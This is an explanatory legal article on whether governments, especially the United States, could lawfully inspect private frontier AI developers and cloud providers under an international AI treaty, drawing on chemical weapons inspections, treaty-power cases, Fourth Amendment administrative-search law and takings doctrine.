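# Legal authority to inspect privately owned AI developers and cloud providers

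## What an inspection of a private AI company requires in law

Private companies build and house most of the world's advanced artificial intelligence. A *frontier developer* is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. A *cloud provider* is a company that rents out computing power in its data centers, often to frontier developers. If governments agreed to limit how companies train such models, inspectors would have to enter private property and examine private machines and records to check that companies complied. Inspection law determines who may enter, what they may examine, and what happens to a company that refuses.

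No treaty yet provides for inspections of private AI companies. The case for them is that a government may refuse to restrain its own AI industry if it cannot trust that its rivals are restraining theirs, as Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, estimates that only five to ten of the world's largest companies would need to be checked, because training at the frontier takes more chips, electricity and money than almost anyone else can obtain.

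A treaty is a promise between states. A state can promise that inspectors will see a training log, but the company that keeps the log on its server has made no such promise. This problem arose less often under older arms treaties. Inspectors under START I, the 1991 missile treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, made hundreds of visits in its first few years, mostly to military sites, where the government could order staff to let them in.

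### A rented hall

Suppose a developer trains its next model in a hall that it rents inside a cloud provider's data center. The cloud provider owns the chips, employs the technicians and meters the power, but leases the building from a property company. The developer's engineers work in another city and hold the code, the training records and the keys to the encrypted model. Once the model is on sale, businesses and the public type questions into it, and logs record the questions and answers.

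An inspection of this building involves the separate legal interests of the developer, the cloud provider, the landlord and the users.

### From treaty to company

The best-developed model for reaching private firms comes from the chemical industry. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, reaches ordinary commercial plants as well as arsenals. Under its Article VII, in the text on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, each member state must forbid people and companies on its territory to do what the treaty forbids the state itself. Each state does this through its own constitutional processes. The usual means is *implementing legislation*, a domestic statute that turns a state's treaty promise into duties on people and companies. (Domestic courts apply some treaties directly, without a further statute. Lawyers call these *self-executing*.)

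Each state must also name a National Authority, an office that deals with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) on the country's behalf. The OPCW advises legislators that national law must require companies to report to this office, which uses the reports for the country's declarations. Chemical companies therefore answer to their own governments, which in turn answer to the OPCW.

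In the United States, Congress passed the statute implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1998, and the Commerce Department wrote the detailed rules. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft AI treaty with commentary, cites the statute and rules as precedent for a state binding its private industry to keep an international commitment. The precedent is a fair one, but it also shows that inspections depend on domestic law. If a government joined an AI treaty and its legislature never passed such a statute, the government could be in breach of the treaty, while a company that turned inspectors away would, in most cases, have done nothing unlawful.

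A domestic regulator acts under the law of the country where the company operates and can seek penalties there, whereas an international inspector's rights bind the state. Under the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, inspectors have a right of "unimpeded access" to the site and choose what to inspect. But the state may reject individual inspectors before any visit, send its own people with them, sit in on staff interviews and object to questions it considers irrelevant.

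In the United States, officials of the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) lead each inspection of a declared commercial facility under the bureau's *Part 716* rules. The head of the escort team decides whether the foreign inspectors' request to see a room or a record is reasonable. If the company refuses entry, the bureau goes to court while the inspectors wait.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors may not operate any part of a plant and must ask the plant's representative to do it. At a chemical plant, this is mostly a matter of safety. But testing an AI model means running it, so an AI treaty that copied the rule would have the odd result that the developer's own engineers ran the tests while the inspector watched.

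### What an inspector would ask to see

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists what inspectors would do at data centers and at developers' offices. At a data center, they would match chip identifiers against the declared inventory, add up the site's total computing power, read the chips' activity logs and the records of large training runs, and look for signs of tampering. At a developer's offices, they would review code, check that the company applies the safeguards and runs the tests it claims to, and interview key staff. Baker and colleagues add power sensors, whose readings should match the jobs the company declared, and taps on the network cables between chips.

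The most sensitive item is the *model weights*, the numbers learned in training that make up a model, because anyone who copies them has the model. In the rented hall, the things an inspector might want would probably be located as follows.

| What the inspector asks for | What it could reveal | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip counts and identifiers | More computing power than the state declared | Cloud provider |
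| Power readings | Work that the declared jobs do not explain | Cloud provider, perhaps also the landlord |
| Job records (which customer used how many chips, and for how long) | A large training run that nobody declared | Cloud provider |
| Training logs and code | What the run was for and how it was done | Developer |
| Inference logs (what users asked and what the model answered) | How people use the finished model | Developer, though the users wrote half of it |
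| Access to the model (a chance to put test questions to it) | Dangerous abilities, weak safeguards | Developer |
| Model weights | The model itself | Developer, in encrypted form on the cloud provider's machines |
| Interviews | Contradictions, worries, concealed work | Employees of both companies |

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection of data centers as "currently deployable", but notes that visits take a lot of labor and cannot provide continuous monitoring. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) would fill that gap with cameras, probably the inspectors' own, pointed at the chips to check that nobody adds, removes or alters any. Cameras require broader legal authority than visits, because the authorization has to last for months or years and cover recording when no escorts are present.

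### Six forms of access

The forms of access below are listed roughly from weakest to strongest. The labels come from American law, and European and Chinese law categorize these forms differently.

A company can refuse an inspection that rests on **consent**, and refusal by itself carries no legal penalty. The US chemical weapons statute, printed in govinfo's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse*, allows a company to withhold consent "for any reason or no reason", though officials may then seek a warrant. Some of the closest access that outsiders have to American AI companies rests on consent. The law firm King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) describes Executive Order 14409, a White House order of June 2026 that lets developers choose whether to hand over models for cybersecurity testing up to 30 days before release. In September 2026, as Ough reported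 in *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?* (2026), the developer Anthropic pledged to host *embedded evaluators*, outside assessors who work inside the company with access close to that of an employee. They would get desks, badges and a right to publish key findings without the company's editing. A company can usually withdraw what it has volunteered. Ough recalls that OpenAI announced a safety unit in 2023 and dissolved it within a year.

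Governments can put pressure on developers to accept inspection even without a legal power to enter their premises. Belfield suggests allowing large purchases of advanced chips only by developers that accept oversight. A developer could still refuse, but it could not then buy the chips it needs for large-scale training.

A company can agree to inspections in advance by signing a **contract**. If it later refuses one, it is in breach and faces damages or the loss of whatever the contract supplied. Cloud customers already accept similar terms. Lu notes in *Compute Monitoring* (2025) that Amazon's cloud division reserves the right to investigate suspected violations of its use policy. However, a contract generally binds only the parties to it, and a rich enough party may prefer to pay damages than allow an inspection.

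An **information demand** requires a company to send a public agency the information the agency specifies, without anyone entering the building. Examples include subpoenas and *civil investigative demands*, which US agencies use to compel documents, answers or testimony before any lawsuit. The company can normally get *precompliance review*, in which a neutral decision-maker reviews the demand before the company can be punished for refusing. If the company loses and still refuses, it faces a court order and then penalties for contempt, and some statutes add fines.

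A Senate bill of July 2026, S.5061, would require developers of the most capable models to give the National Security Agency the models' weights, and the software needed to run them, at least 21 days before release. The fine for withholding access would start at $100,000 a day. A companion bill, S.5054, would require large data centers to disclose their electricity and water use and would void confidentiality clauses that prevented disclosure, which could also affect landlords and utilities. Neither bill is law, and the law firm King & Spalding thought them unlikely to pass in their current form before the session ended.

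An **administrative warrant** is a court order allowing a regulatory inspection. The judge asks whether officials chose the site by neutral standards; they need not suspect the company of anything. This suits a *routine inspection*, a treaty visit to a declared site that inspectors choose by neutral criteria. The process can be quick; a chemical plant, for example, has four hours after notice to consent before the Commerce Department's bureau starts seeking a warrant. Anyone who obstructs the inspection after a judge has approved it risks punishment for contempt or for a separate offence under the statute.

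The legislature authorizes **warrantless inspections** in advance, and no judge reviews the particular visit beforehand. US courts accept this in a *closely regulated industry*, meaning a trade under especially heavy regulation, if the statute sets adequate limits. Refusal typically leads to a fine or the loss of a license. The rented hall would be hard to fit into that category today. The law firm Morgan Lewis' *Global Data Center Projects Face Expanding US National Security Scrutiny* (2026) describes a growing number of separate rules on investment, exports and data, but no comprehensive framework for data centers.

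A **criminal search warrant** gives officials the most coercive power and is the hardest to get. A judge must find probable cause to believe that someone committed a crime, and the warrant must name the place and the things that officers may search for. Officers can enter without the company's consent, by force if necessary, and anyone who obstructs them may commit a further crime. This power is nearly useless for routine treaty inspections, because nobody has accused the company of anything. It matters for a *challenge inspection*, which one state requests because it suspects another of a violation.

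None of these six alone gives a foreign inspector access. The implementing statute has to grant it explicitly, because an agency's right to read a developer's logs for its own purposes does not include the right to show them to an international team.

### Whose consent counts

Under the chemical weapons statute, US officials must seek consent from the owner, operator, occupant or person in charge of a site before they inspect it. At a chemical plant, one company often fills all of these roles. In a rented data hall, a landlord may own the building, a cloud provider may operate it, and an AI developer may occupy the part to be inspected. Congress wrote no rule for cases where the landlord consents but the developer refuses.

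The Commerce Department's rules also do not settle whether a cloud provider can consent to an inspection of a developer's records. The person who consents affirms that they have the authority to do so, and the consent then covers interviews and any area, item or record the inspectors need. Read literally, the rules would let the cloud provider's site manager give inspectors access to the developer's confidential training records. It is hard to imagine a court accepting that for files the manager has no right, and quite possibly no means, to open.

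Lu reviews what the three dominant cloud providers, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, promise their customers. All three offer encryption and "confidential computing", which prevents the provider from reading data even while the chips are processing it. Amazon and Microsoft also let customers hold their own keys. Even a willing provider in that position can show an inspector the chips and the power bill but not what the developer was training.

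Lu similarly argues that a law requiring providers to report objective measures, such as how much processing power a customer used and for how long, would probably survive a constitutional challenge, but that a law requiring them to open customers' encrypted data might not. Lu's reason is that customers can keep a reasonable expectation of privacy in such data, though the courts have not yet settled the question for cloud storage.

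A government also cannot easily avoid the constitutional limits on searching a developer by requiring its cloud provider to do the search. US courts have accepted evidence from technology companies that chose, for their own business reasons, to scan customers' files for child abuse images. Lu expects a different result if a statute forces a provider to search data it would not otherwise search, because the provider may then count as an agent of the government and be subject to the same limits. The government could reply that the developer agreed to the search by accepting the provider's terms of service, but Lu says the success of that argument depends on how specific and clear the terms were.

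The developer's consent has limits. The developer can hand over its inference logs, but users may have a separate claim to what they typed. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* describes how the Supreme Court, in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), protected a phone customer's location records even though the phone companies held them. The developer can also send its engineers to be interviewed, but it cannot waive an engineer's right against self-incrimination. Some information can be disclosed only with the government's permission. For example, even if a chemical company consents, inspectors may see technology under US arms export controls only if the government authorizes it.

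Inspectors may also need records from a developer that has already left the cloud provider they are inspecting. When a chemical plant is sold and the old owner keeps the records, the Commerce Department's rules require the old owner to produce them. An AI statute would need such a rule more, because a developer can move its work to another provider's chips far faster than anyone can sell a factory, and it will take the training logs with it.

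## How treaties came to bind US companies, 1920 to 2026

The US Constitution allows the President to make treaties if two-thirds of the senators present agree, and it ranks treaties alongside federal statutes as "the supreme Law of the Land". Another clause allows Congress to pass laws that are "necessary and proper" for carrying out the government's powers, including the power to make treaties. Together, these clauses let the federal government require American companies to comply with promises it has made to foreign states.

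### Birds and the treaty power

The founding case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Missouri v. Holland* (1920). In 1913 Congress had passed a law to protect migratory birds, but two federal district courts held that Congress had no power to do so. In 1916 the United States signed a treaty with Great Britain to protect birds that flew between the United States and Canada. Each side promised to ask its legislature for the necessary laws, and in 1918 Congress passed a new act. Missouri sued to stop a federal game warden from enforcing it.

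Missouri's lawyers argued that the President and the Senate could not use a treaty to gain a power the Constitution had left to the states. Otherwise, the lawyers warned, a treaty might dictate the times of state elections or give a state to a foreign power. The federal government's lawyers replied that the Constitution forbids states to make treaties, so if the federal government could not make a treaty on a subject, no one could.

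Missouri lost the case. According to the Center for the Study of Federalism's *Missouri v. Holland*, Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes acknowledged that the act might have exceeded Congress's powers without a treaty. But he wrote that if the treaty was valid, "there can be no dispute about the validity of the statute" that carried it out. Congress can therefore implement a valid treaty through a law it might otherwise have lacked the power to pass.

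After *Holland*, which concerned the powers of the states, the Supreme Court considered the rights of individuals in *Reid v. Covert* (1957). Clarice Covert had killed her husband, an Air Force sergeant, at a base in England, and an American court-martial tried her without a jury. The government relied partly on an agreement with Britain that gave US military courts jurisdiction over such cases. The Court held that the military could not try her. Justice Hugo Black, writing for four justices, said that no agreement with a foreign nation could give Congress a power "free from the restraints of the Constitution". Two more justices agreed only with the result, and only for capital crimes, but Black's principle is now widely accepted. Under that principle, an AI treaty with China could not waive a company's protection against unreasonable searches.

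### Why an inspection treaty needs a statute

American courts may be unable to enforce a valid treaty. The government's lawyers in *Holland* had distinguished a treaty that "operates of itself" from one that is "only promissory", which Congress must put into effect. The leading modern case is *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). Texas had sentenced José Medellín, a Mexican citizen, to death for murder. The police had never told him that he could contact his consulate, although a treaty required them to. The International Court of Justice ruled in 2004 that the United States must reconsider his case and those of about 50 other Mexicans. President George W. Bush told state courts to comply. The Texas courts refused, and the Supreme Court sided with Texas.

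The Court's test for self-execution starts with the treaty's text. Under the UN Charter, each member "undertakes to comply" with the international court's decisions. The majority read this as a promise of later action by the President and Congress, not an order to judges. Domestic courts can apply a treaty directly only if its text shows that it was meant to be applied that way and the United States ratified it on those terms. Otherwise Congress must pass a statute to give the treaty domestic effect, and the President cannot do so by order.

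An inspection treaty would almost certainly not be self-executing, so Congress would have to pass a law to give it domestic effect. Rotunda, in *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, a 1998 article critical of the treaty, notes that the convention is not self-executing. Wording a treaty to be self-executing would not help much, because it could hardly make turning away an inspector a crime. Federal courts cannot create crimes and have generally left it to Congress to define them. Only Congress can appropriate the money to pay inspectors.

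### The poisoned doorknob

The chemical weapons statute reached the Supreme Court through the prosecution of Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania. After learning that her husband had fathered a child with her close friend, Bond stole an arsenic compound from her employer, bought another chemical online and spread them on the friend's car door, mailbox and doorknob. The friend suffered a minor burn, which she easily treated with water, according to SCOTUSblog's *Bond v. United States*. Federal prosecutors charged Bond with using a chemical weapon, and she received six years in prison. The Justice Department argued that the treaty power was enough to justify the law, and The New York Times found support for that position in *Holland*.

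In *Bond v. United States* (2014), all nine justices of the U.S. Supreme Court sided with Bond, but for different reasons. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote for six of them that Congress must say so clearly if it wants a statute to cover local crimes that the states normally handle. Preventing chemical warfare, he wrote, did not require the federal government "to reach into the kitchen cupboard". Because the chemical weapons statute did not apply to Bond, the six had no need to reconsider *Holland*.

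The other three justices thought that the statute plainly applied to Bond and that applying it to her was unconstitutional. Justice Antonin Scalia, joined by Justice Clarence Thomas, argued that the Constitution lets Congress help the President *make* treaties, for example by paying negotiators, but that Congress needs some other power to carry out a treaty already made. Thomas, in an opinion that Scalia joined in full and Justice Samuel Alito in most parts, would have limited treaties to matters of international intercourse and excluded purely domestic ones. The law professor Rosenkranz, in *Justice Scalia's masterful concurrence in Bond v. United States*, called the majority's point "relatively uninteresting" and the concurrences' "extremely important". *Bond v. United States and Congress's Role in Implementing Treaties* gives more weight to the fact that only three justices would have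 enforced limits on the treaty power and only two would have narrowed Congress's power to implement treaties.

*Holland* therefore remains the law. An AI treaty would probably meet Thomas's test, because a country that restrains its developers in exchange for a rival's restraint is dealing with a foreign power. Scalia's argument is a greater threat to such a treaty because it applies regardless of the treaty's subject.

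### What the draft AI treaties would require of companies

States have already negotiated one treaty on AI, the Council of Europe's framework convention on AI and human rights, which the United States signed in 2024. Each state may either apply the treaty's obligations to private companies or address the risks by other suitable measures. The treaty gives no international inspector a right to enter a company's premises.

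*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft published in November 2025, is much more demanding. Each state would promise not to let "any entity within its jurisdiction" train a model with more than 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps of training. Some models on the market in 2025 had already used more. A company could train a model with between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP only after its government had reported the run, with all the training code and data, to an international technical body. US and Chinese inspectors at the facility would also have to approve the run in writing.

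The treaty would require any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (worth about $500,000 in 2025) to be in a declared facility under continuous monitoring. The United States and China could place auditors inside high-risk organizations. If the treaty's executive council called a challenge inspection, the host country would have 24 hours to grant access. Confidentiality agreements could not stop employees from reporting violations.

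The draft relies on each state to impose these duties on companies under its own law. Each state would have to enact penalties for forbidden research and assign a domestic agency to apply them.

### Could Congress act without a treaty?

For most of this, Congress would not need *Holland*. The Supreme Court now reads the power over interstate commerce far more broadly than the judges who struck down the bird law of 1913. Congress may regulate economic activity that, taken as a whole, substantially affects interstate commerce. In *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), that was enough to cover marijuana that patients grew at home for their own use. Frontier training is a much easier case. A developer buys chips made abroad, rents data halls in several states and sells its models across the country. An inspection statute limited to commercial developers and cloud providers would very likely survive on the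 commerce power alone. (*Bond* does not suggest otherwise. As the Congressional Research Service's *Bond v. United States* (2014) points out, the commerce question was not before the Court.)

The commerce power is less certain to cover noncommercial activity. In *United States v. Lopez* (1995), the Court struck down a federal ban on guns near schools because carrying a gun is not an economic activity. The draft agreement would restrict research into more efficient training methods, and some of the people doing that research sell nothing. Under *Raich*, Congress can regulate local activity if exempting it would undermine a wider scheme, which helps the government. The treaty power would still be a useful second basis for such a law. After *Bond*, Congress would need to state plainly that the law covers graduate students as well as data centers.

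Whatever power Congress relied on to pass the statute, it could not order state officials to enforce it. In *Printz v. United States* (1997), the Court struck down a provision that made local police chiefs and sheriffs run background checks on handgun buyers. Under the draft, "domestic authorities" would be expected to find hidden clusters through sales records, interviews, electricity data and sting operations. In the United States, federal agents would have to do this work, unless states volunteered or accepted federal money in exchange for helping.

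*Printz* left open whether Congress may require states simply to supply information, which could matter for electricity records that state regulators hold. Congress could also override state AI laws that conflicted with the inspections. Courts have not settled whether a treaty could loosen the rule in *Printz*.

### Agreements that bypass the Senate's two-thirds vote

Presidents often make international agreements without the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. In a congressional-executive agreement, ordinary majorities in both houses approve the deal. Congress did this for the SALT I interim agreement on missiles in 1972 and for the North American Free Trade Agreement in 1993. The approving statute can include inspection duties and penalties, so the result for a company would be much the same as under a treaty. *Holland* less clearly supports such a statute, because it concerned a treaty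 approved by the Senate. This matters fairly little for large commercial developers, because Congress can regulate them under its commerce power.

A sole executive agreement, which the President makes without Congress, is much weaker, though it can sometimes change a company's legal position. In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), the Supreme Court let the President suspend American companies' lawsuits against Iran as part of the deal that freed the embassy hostages. But the justices relied on statutes and on Congress's long acceptance of such settlements. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Court ruled against President Truman because he had seized private steel mills during the Korean War without statutory authority.

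A President could use a sole executive agreement to open federal laboratories to foreign inspectors, or to promise that agencies would use their existing powers to collect information. He could not use one to create a new duty for private developers to admit foreign inspectors, or a fine for refusing. The Arms Control and Disarmament Act also requires a treaty or legislation for any commitment to limit US armaments "in a militarily significant manner". Whether those words cover a limit on commercial AI training is debatable.

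### Foreign inspectors and federal power

Opponents of the Chemical Weapons Convention argued that foreign inspectors would exercise the power of the US government. The Constitution's Appointments Clause requires the President, a court or the head of a department to appoint officers who wield significant federal authority. Pilon, of the Cato Institute, told a Senate subcommittee before ratification that foreign officials could not carry out inspections under the authority of federal law, because Americans had no way to hold them accountable. He credited this argument to the law professor John Yoo and added his own argument that the people had never given Congress a power it could hand to foreigners.

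Yoo had also suggested remedies. A judge could issue a warrant before each inspection, or the Secretary of Commerce could review each demand. Pilon thought these would defeat the purpose, because other countries could put the same obstacles in the way of inspectors, and he concluded that there appeared "to be no way out of this dilemma."

Congress found a solution similar to those Yoo proposed. US officials lead the inspections, and judges issue warrants when companies refuse. International inspectors observe, ask questions and report to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, but they make no decisions under American law. OPCW teams have inspected American plants on these terms for more than two decades. Pilon overstated the dilemma, at least for a treaty of this kind.

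His objection is much stronger against the superintelligence draft, which would let foreign inspectors and international officials make decisions that bind a private company. A Chinese inspector could stop an American company's training run by withholding written approval. The international technical body could order a pause in training already under way, and its director-general could change the FLOP thresholds for 30 days without asking anyone first.

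A federal appeals court considered a milder version of the problem in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. EPA* (2006). After the United States ratified the Montreal Protocol, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, the member states agreed on further limits. An environmental group asked the court to enforce those limits. The court refused, and said that treating the later decisions as binding law would raise serious constitutional questions about delegation. The superintelligence draft cites US law under the Montreal Protocol as a precedent for binding private industry, but that precedent includes this refusal to enforce limits agreed after ratification.

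Congress could have an American agency license training runs and adopt new thresholds by regulation. That would answer the objection if the agency could say no to the inspectors. But if the statute required the agency to refuse every license that a Chinese inspector opposed, a court might see little difference from letting the inspector decide.

### When access becomes a taking

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. A visit by inspectors is unlikely to count as a taking. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court held that California had taken property by making farms admit union organizers for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. But the majority said that health and safety inspections would generally not be takings, nor would access that the government reasonably requires in return for a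 license.

Equipment that stays on the premises carries more legal risk. The Supreme Court held in *Loretto v. Teleprompter Manhattan CATV Corp.* (1982) that a New York law requiring landlords to accept a cable company's wires and small boxes on their buildings was a taking, however little space the equipment occupied. Cameras and network taps fixed inside a data hall for years look rather similar. Congress could try to avoid the problem by licensing large training runs and making the equipment a condition of the license. The superintelligence draft points out that two federal inspectors are stationed at every commercial nuclear plant and that slaughterhouses cannot operate without inspectors on site.

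Unlike AI developers, though, those industries already need federal approval to operate. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Court refused to treat permission to sell raisins as a benefit the government could condition on growers giving up part of their crop. A developer could argue that permission to train a model is not such a benefit either.

*Horne* also established that the rule against uncompensated seizures covers movable goods as fully as land, which matters for the forced relocation of chips. The draft would leave large data centers in place and in private ownership, but clusters of fewer than 1,000 H100-equivalents would have to move to secured facilities. Their owners would keep title and use the chips remotely. A court could well call this a physical taking, though an owner who can still use the chips has lost less than their full value. The draft accepts that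 the government may have to pay compensation, and suggests buying the chips outright or subsidizing the owners' electricity. At the 2025 price used in the draft, a 1,000-chip cluster would cost about $31 million.

A ban on large training runs would leave the chips in place but make them less valuable. For such restrictions, courts usually weigh the owner's loss, the owner's reasonable expectations and the character of the government's action, and the owner usually loses. *Andrus v. Allard* (1979) involved the statute that Missouri had challenged. Dealers could no longer sell artifacts containing the feathers of protected birds, even if they had acquired them before the law protected the birds. The Court found no taking, partly because the dealers could still keep the artifacts and display them for a fee. Similarly, a company could still run older models on its chips under the draft. Its case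 would be stronger if inspectors could not verify what the chips were doing and the company had to switch them off. Even then, the Court has said that owners of movable property should expect that new rules may make it worthless.

In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), the Court held that trade secrets can also be property, and that the government could owe a pesticide maker compensation for disclosing data it had promised to keep confidential. The superintelligence draft would bar inspectors from taking data out of a training facility, but would require states to give the international body copies of a model in training on request. If the US government promised a developer confidentiality and then released its model weights, it could owe the developer a very large sum.

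A company that proves a taking normally receives money, and the government's program continues. In 1994, Barry Kellman and Edward Tanzman, who supported the chemical weapons treaty, proposed treating unlawful searches similarly. Congress would forbid courts to stop an inspection but let companies sue for damages afterwards. Rotunda objected that the Takings Clause is the only constitutional provision whose violation money can cure, so an unreasonable search remains unconstitutional even if the government pays for it.

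## When US officials may inspect a business, 1967 to 2026

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids "unreasonable searches and seizures" and allows warrants only on probable cause. Most disputes about it concern the police, but since 1967 the Supreme Court has also applied it to housing inspectors, fire inspectors and other regulators. In *Johnson v. Smith*, a federal appeals court opinion about dog kennels, Hartz (2024) reviews the cases that decide when such officials need a warrant.

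### The origin of the administrative warrant

In *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967), a San Francisco housing inspector learned during an annual inspection that a tenant, Roland Camara, was living on the ground floor in violation of the building's permit. Camara refused several times to let inspectors in without a warrant, and the city charged him with a crime. The Supreme Court sided with him, reasoning that without a warrant, an occupant cannot tell whether the law calls for an inspection of his premises, how far the inspector may go, or whether the inspector has any authority.

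That ruling could have ended routine inspections, because an inspector on an annual round has no reason to suspect any particular apartment. The Court avoided this by loosening the meaning of probable cause. A judge may approve an inspection if the building meets reasonable standards set in advance, which can be based on the time since the last visit, the type of building or the condition of the area. In *See v. City of Seattle*, decided with *Camara*, the Court extended the same protection to businesses, ruling for a warehouse owner convicted of turning away a fire inspector.

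A judge could therefore approve an inspection of a data center because a year had passed since the last one, or because the building held more than a certain number of chips.

### Liquor, guns, mines and junkyards

The Court soon made exceptions. In *Colonnade Catering Corp. v. United States* (1970), a federal tax agent attending a party at a New York catering business noticed a possible liquor tax violation. Agents later asked the company's president to open a locked storeroom. He refused, so one of them broke the lock and took bottles. The Court held that Congress could authorize warrantless inspections of liquor dealers, as English and colonial laws had done and as Congress had done in 1791. But the statute only fined dealers who refused entry and did not authorize agents to break in.

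In *United States v. Biswell* (1972), the Court upheld a warrantless search of a pawnshop's gun storeroom, where an agent had found two sawed-off rifles, even though federal gun control did not have a similarly long history. The Court said that gun violations, unlike building violations, are easy to hide or fix quickly, so inspectors need to visit gun dealers often and unannounced. Licensed dealers also know that they are subject to inspection, and the government sent each of them a copy of the rules every year.

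The government then tried unsuccessfully to extend this reasoning to almost every workplace in the country. In *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978), an electrical and plumbing firm turned away a federal safety inspector who had no warrant. The government argued that the firm was already subject to federal wage and hours laws, and that it could hide violations while an inspector sought a warrant. The Court answered that nearly all businesses are subject to those laws, that most would consent to inspection without a warrant, and that a judge can issue a warrant without telling the company. It also objected that the statute gave officials "almost unbridled discretion" over when and whom to search.

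Congress had written a tighter law for mines. It required at least four inspections a year of underground mines and two of surface mines, and the government set out the safety standards in detail. If a mine turned an inspector away, he could not force his way in but had to ask a court for an order. In *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), the Court allowed these inspections without a warrant. A quarry operator had objected that federal regulation of quarries began only in 1966. The Court replied that requiring a long history of regulation would lead to an absurd result, because officials could never inspect a dangerous new industry such as nuclear power without a warrant. That passage is probably the most useful in the case law for anyone who wants to inspect AI developers.

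*New York v. Burger* (1987) turned these decisions into a test. Police officers had visited a Brooklyn junkyard whose owner had neither the license nor the records that state law required. They copied the identification numbers of vehicles and parts and found that some were stolen. The Court held that officials may inspect a closely regulated business without a warrant if three conditions hold:

- A substantial government interest lies behind the regulation.
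- The regulation would not work if inspectors had to get warrants.
- The statute is a fair substitute for a warrant. It must tell owners to expect inspections and for what purpose, and it must limit the inspectors' choice of time, place and scope.

The junkyard law met all three. Its inspection provision was only three years old, but the Court treated car dismantling as a new branch of the secondhand trade, which New York had inspected without warrants for at least 140 years. The Court also counted 38 similar statutes in other states.

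### Hotels and precompliance review

Los Angeles required hotels to show their guest registers to any police officer on demand. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down the requirement because a hotelkeeper who refused could be punished before any judge had reviewed the demand. For most regulatory searches, a company must have a chance to seek precompliance review, typically by asking a judge to narrow or cancel a subpoena. If officers fear that a hotel will alter its register in the meantime, they can guard the register until the hearing.

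The city also argued that hotels were closely regulated, which would have removed the need for review. The Court replied that it had recognized only four such industries: liquor, firearms, mining and junkyards. Hotels need licenses, collect taxes and meet sanitary standards, but so do many other businesses, and nothing about running a hotel poses "a clear and significant risk to the public welfare". The city also could not cite the register rule itself as proof of close regulation because, as Hartz observes, an inspection law would then justify itself.

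Lower courts have gone beyond that short list and treated other businesses as closely regulated, including commercial trucking, gasoline storage and day care in the provider's home. They disagree about whether a business must be dangerous to qualify. Three federal appeals courts treat danger as one factor among several, while the Eighth Circuit, which covers several Midwestern states, seems to require it.

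*Johnson v. Smith* shows how much *Patel* has strengthened businesses' legal position. Scott Johnson trains bird dogs at his home in Kansas, where state law allowed unannounced inspections, treated a license as consent to them, and charged $200 if nobody made the premises available within 30 minutes. The Tenth Circuit nevertheless sent the case back to the trial court to decide whether kennels like his were closely regulated. Kansas had inspected such kennels without warrants for 33 years, which the judges did not consider a long time. Only nine states allowed similar surprise visits, and owners already had strong reasons to watch how Johnson treated their dogs. The court also declined to group his business with breeders and pet shops, which governments have regulated more heavily.

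Administrative warrants have limits too. In May 2025, Andrew Edison, a federal magistrate judge in Texas, refused to issue one to immigration agents who wanted to search a company's locked rooms for undocumented workers. According to Inside Privacy, a legal blog, the agents also wanted to investigate whether the company made a practice of hiring them. An appeals court had allowed a similar raid in 1981, when employers faced no penalty for hiring undocumented workers. Congress added civil and criminal penalties in 1986, and Edison concluded that the search was now "inherently criminal" and that the agents therefore needed a criminal search warrant. He refused a second application in June.

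His ruling does not bind other courts, and it is in tension with *Burger*, where the junkyard law carried criminal penalties and police officers carried out the inspections. But its reasoning could create a problem for an AI treaty. If Congress made secret training runs a crime, a developer could argue that an inspector looking for one was conducting a criminal investigation.

### Monitoring that never stops

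All these cases involved visits by officials, but the cameras, power sensors and network taps proposed for data centers would stay in place. The closest recent precedent for this kind of ongoing monitoring concerns lobster boats.

Since 2023, Maine has required lobstermen with federal permits to carry GPS trackers, under a plan that the Atlantic states adopted partly to protect right whales from fishing lines. According to the Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Brief in Opposition* (2026), the tracker records a boat's position once a minute when it is moving and once every six hours when it is docked. Regulators chose the one-minute interval because they needed that much detail to tell fishing from travel and to estimate the number of traps. State law keeps the data confidential.

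Frank Thompson, a lobsterman, sued and lost in the First Circuit in *Thompson v. Wilson* (2025). The decision is narrower than it looks, because each side had conceded an important point in the trial court. Maine accepted that the tracking was a search, and the lobstermen accepted that their industry was closely regulated. Thompson tried to withdraw that second concession on appeal, but the judges would not let him.

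Thompson also argued that tracking around the clock was unnecessary, since Maine could record positions less often or only in federal waters. The First Circuit answered that under *Burger* the government must show a need to search without a warrant, but its method only has to serve the purpose reasonably and need not be the least intrusive available. Thompson's alternatives would also have been warrantless searches. In considering whether the rule was a fair substitute for a warrant, the court noted two differences between trackers and visits. Tracking never stops, which favored Thompson, but no official decides whose boat to search, which favored Maine. The court found the searches "minimally intrusive, and sufficiently clear in both timing and scope", as quoted in *Court sides with government regulators over tracking commercial lobster boats* (Noyes, 2025).

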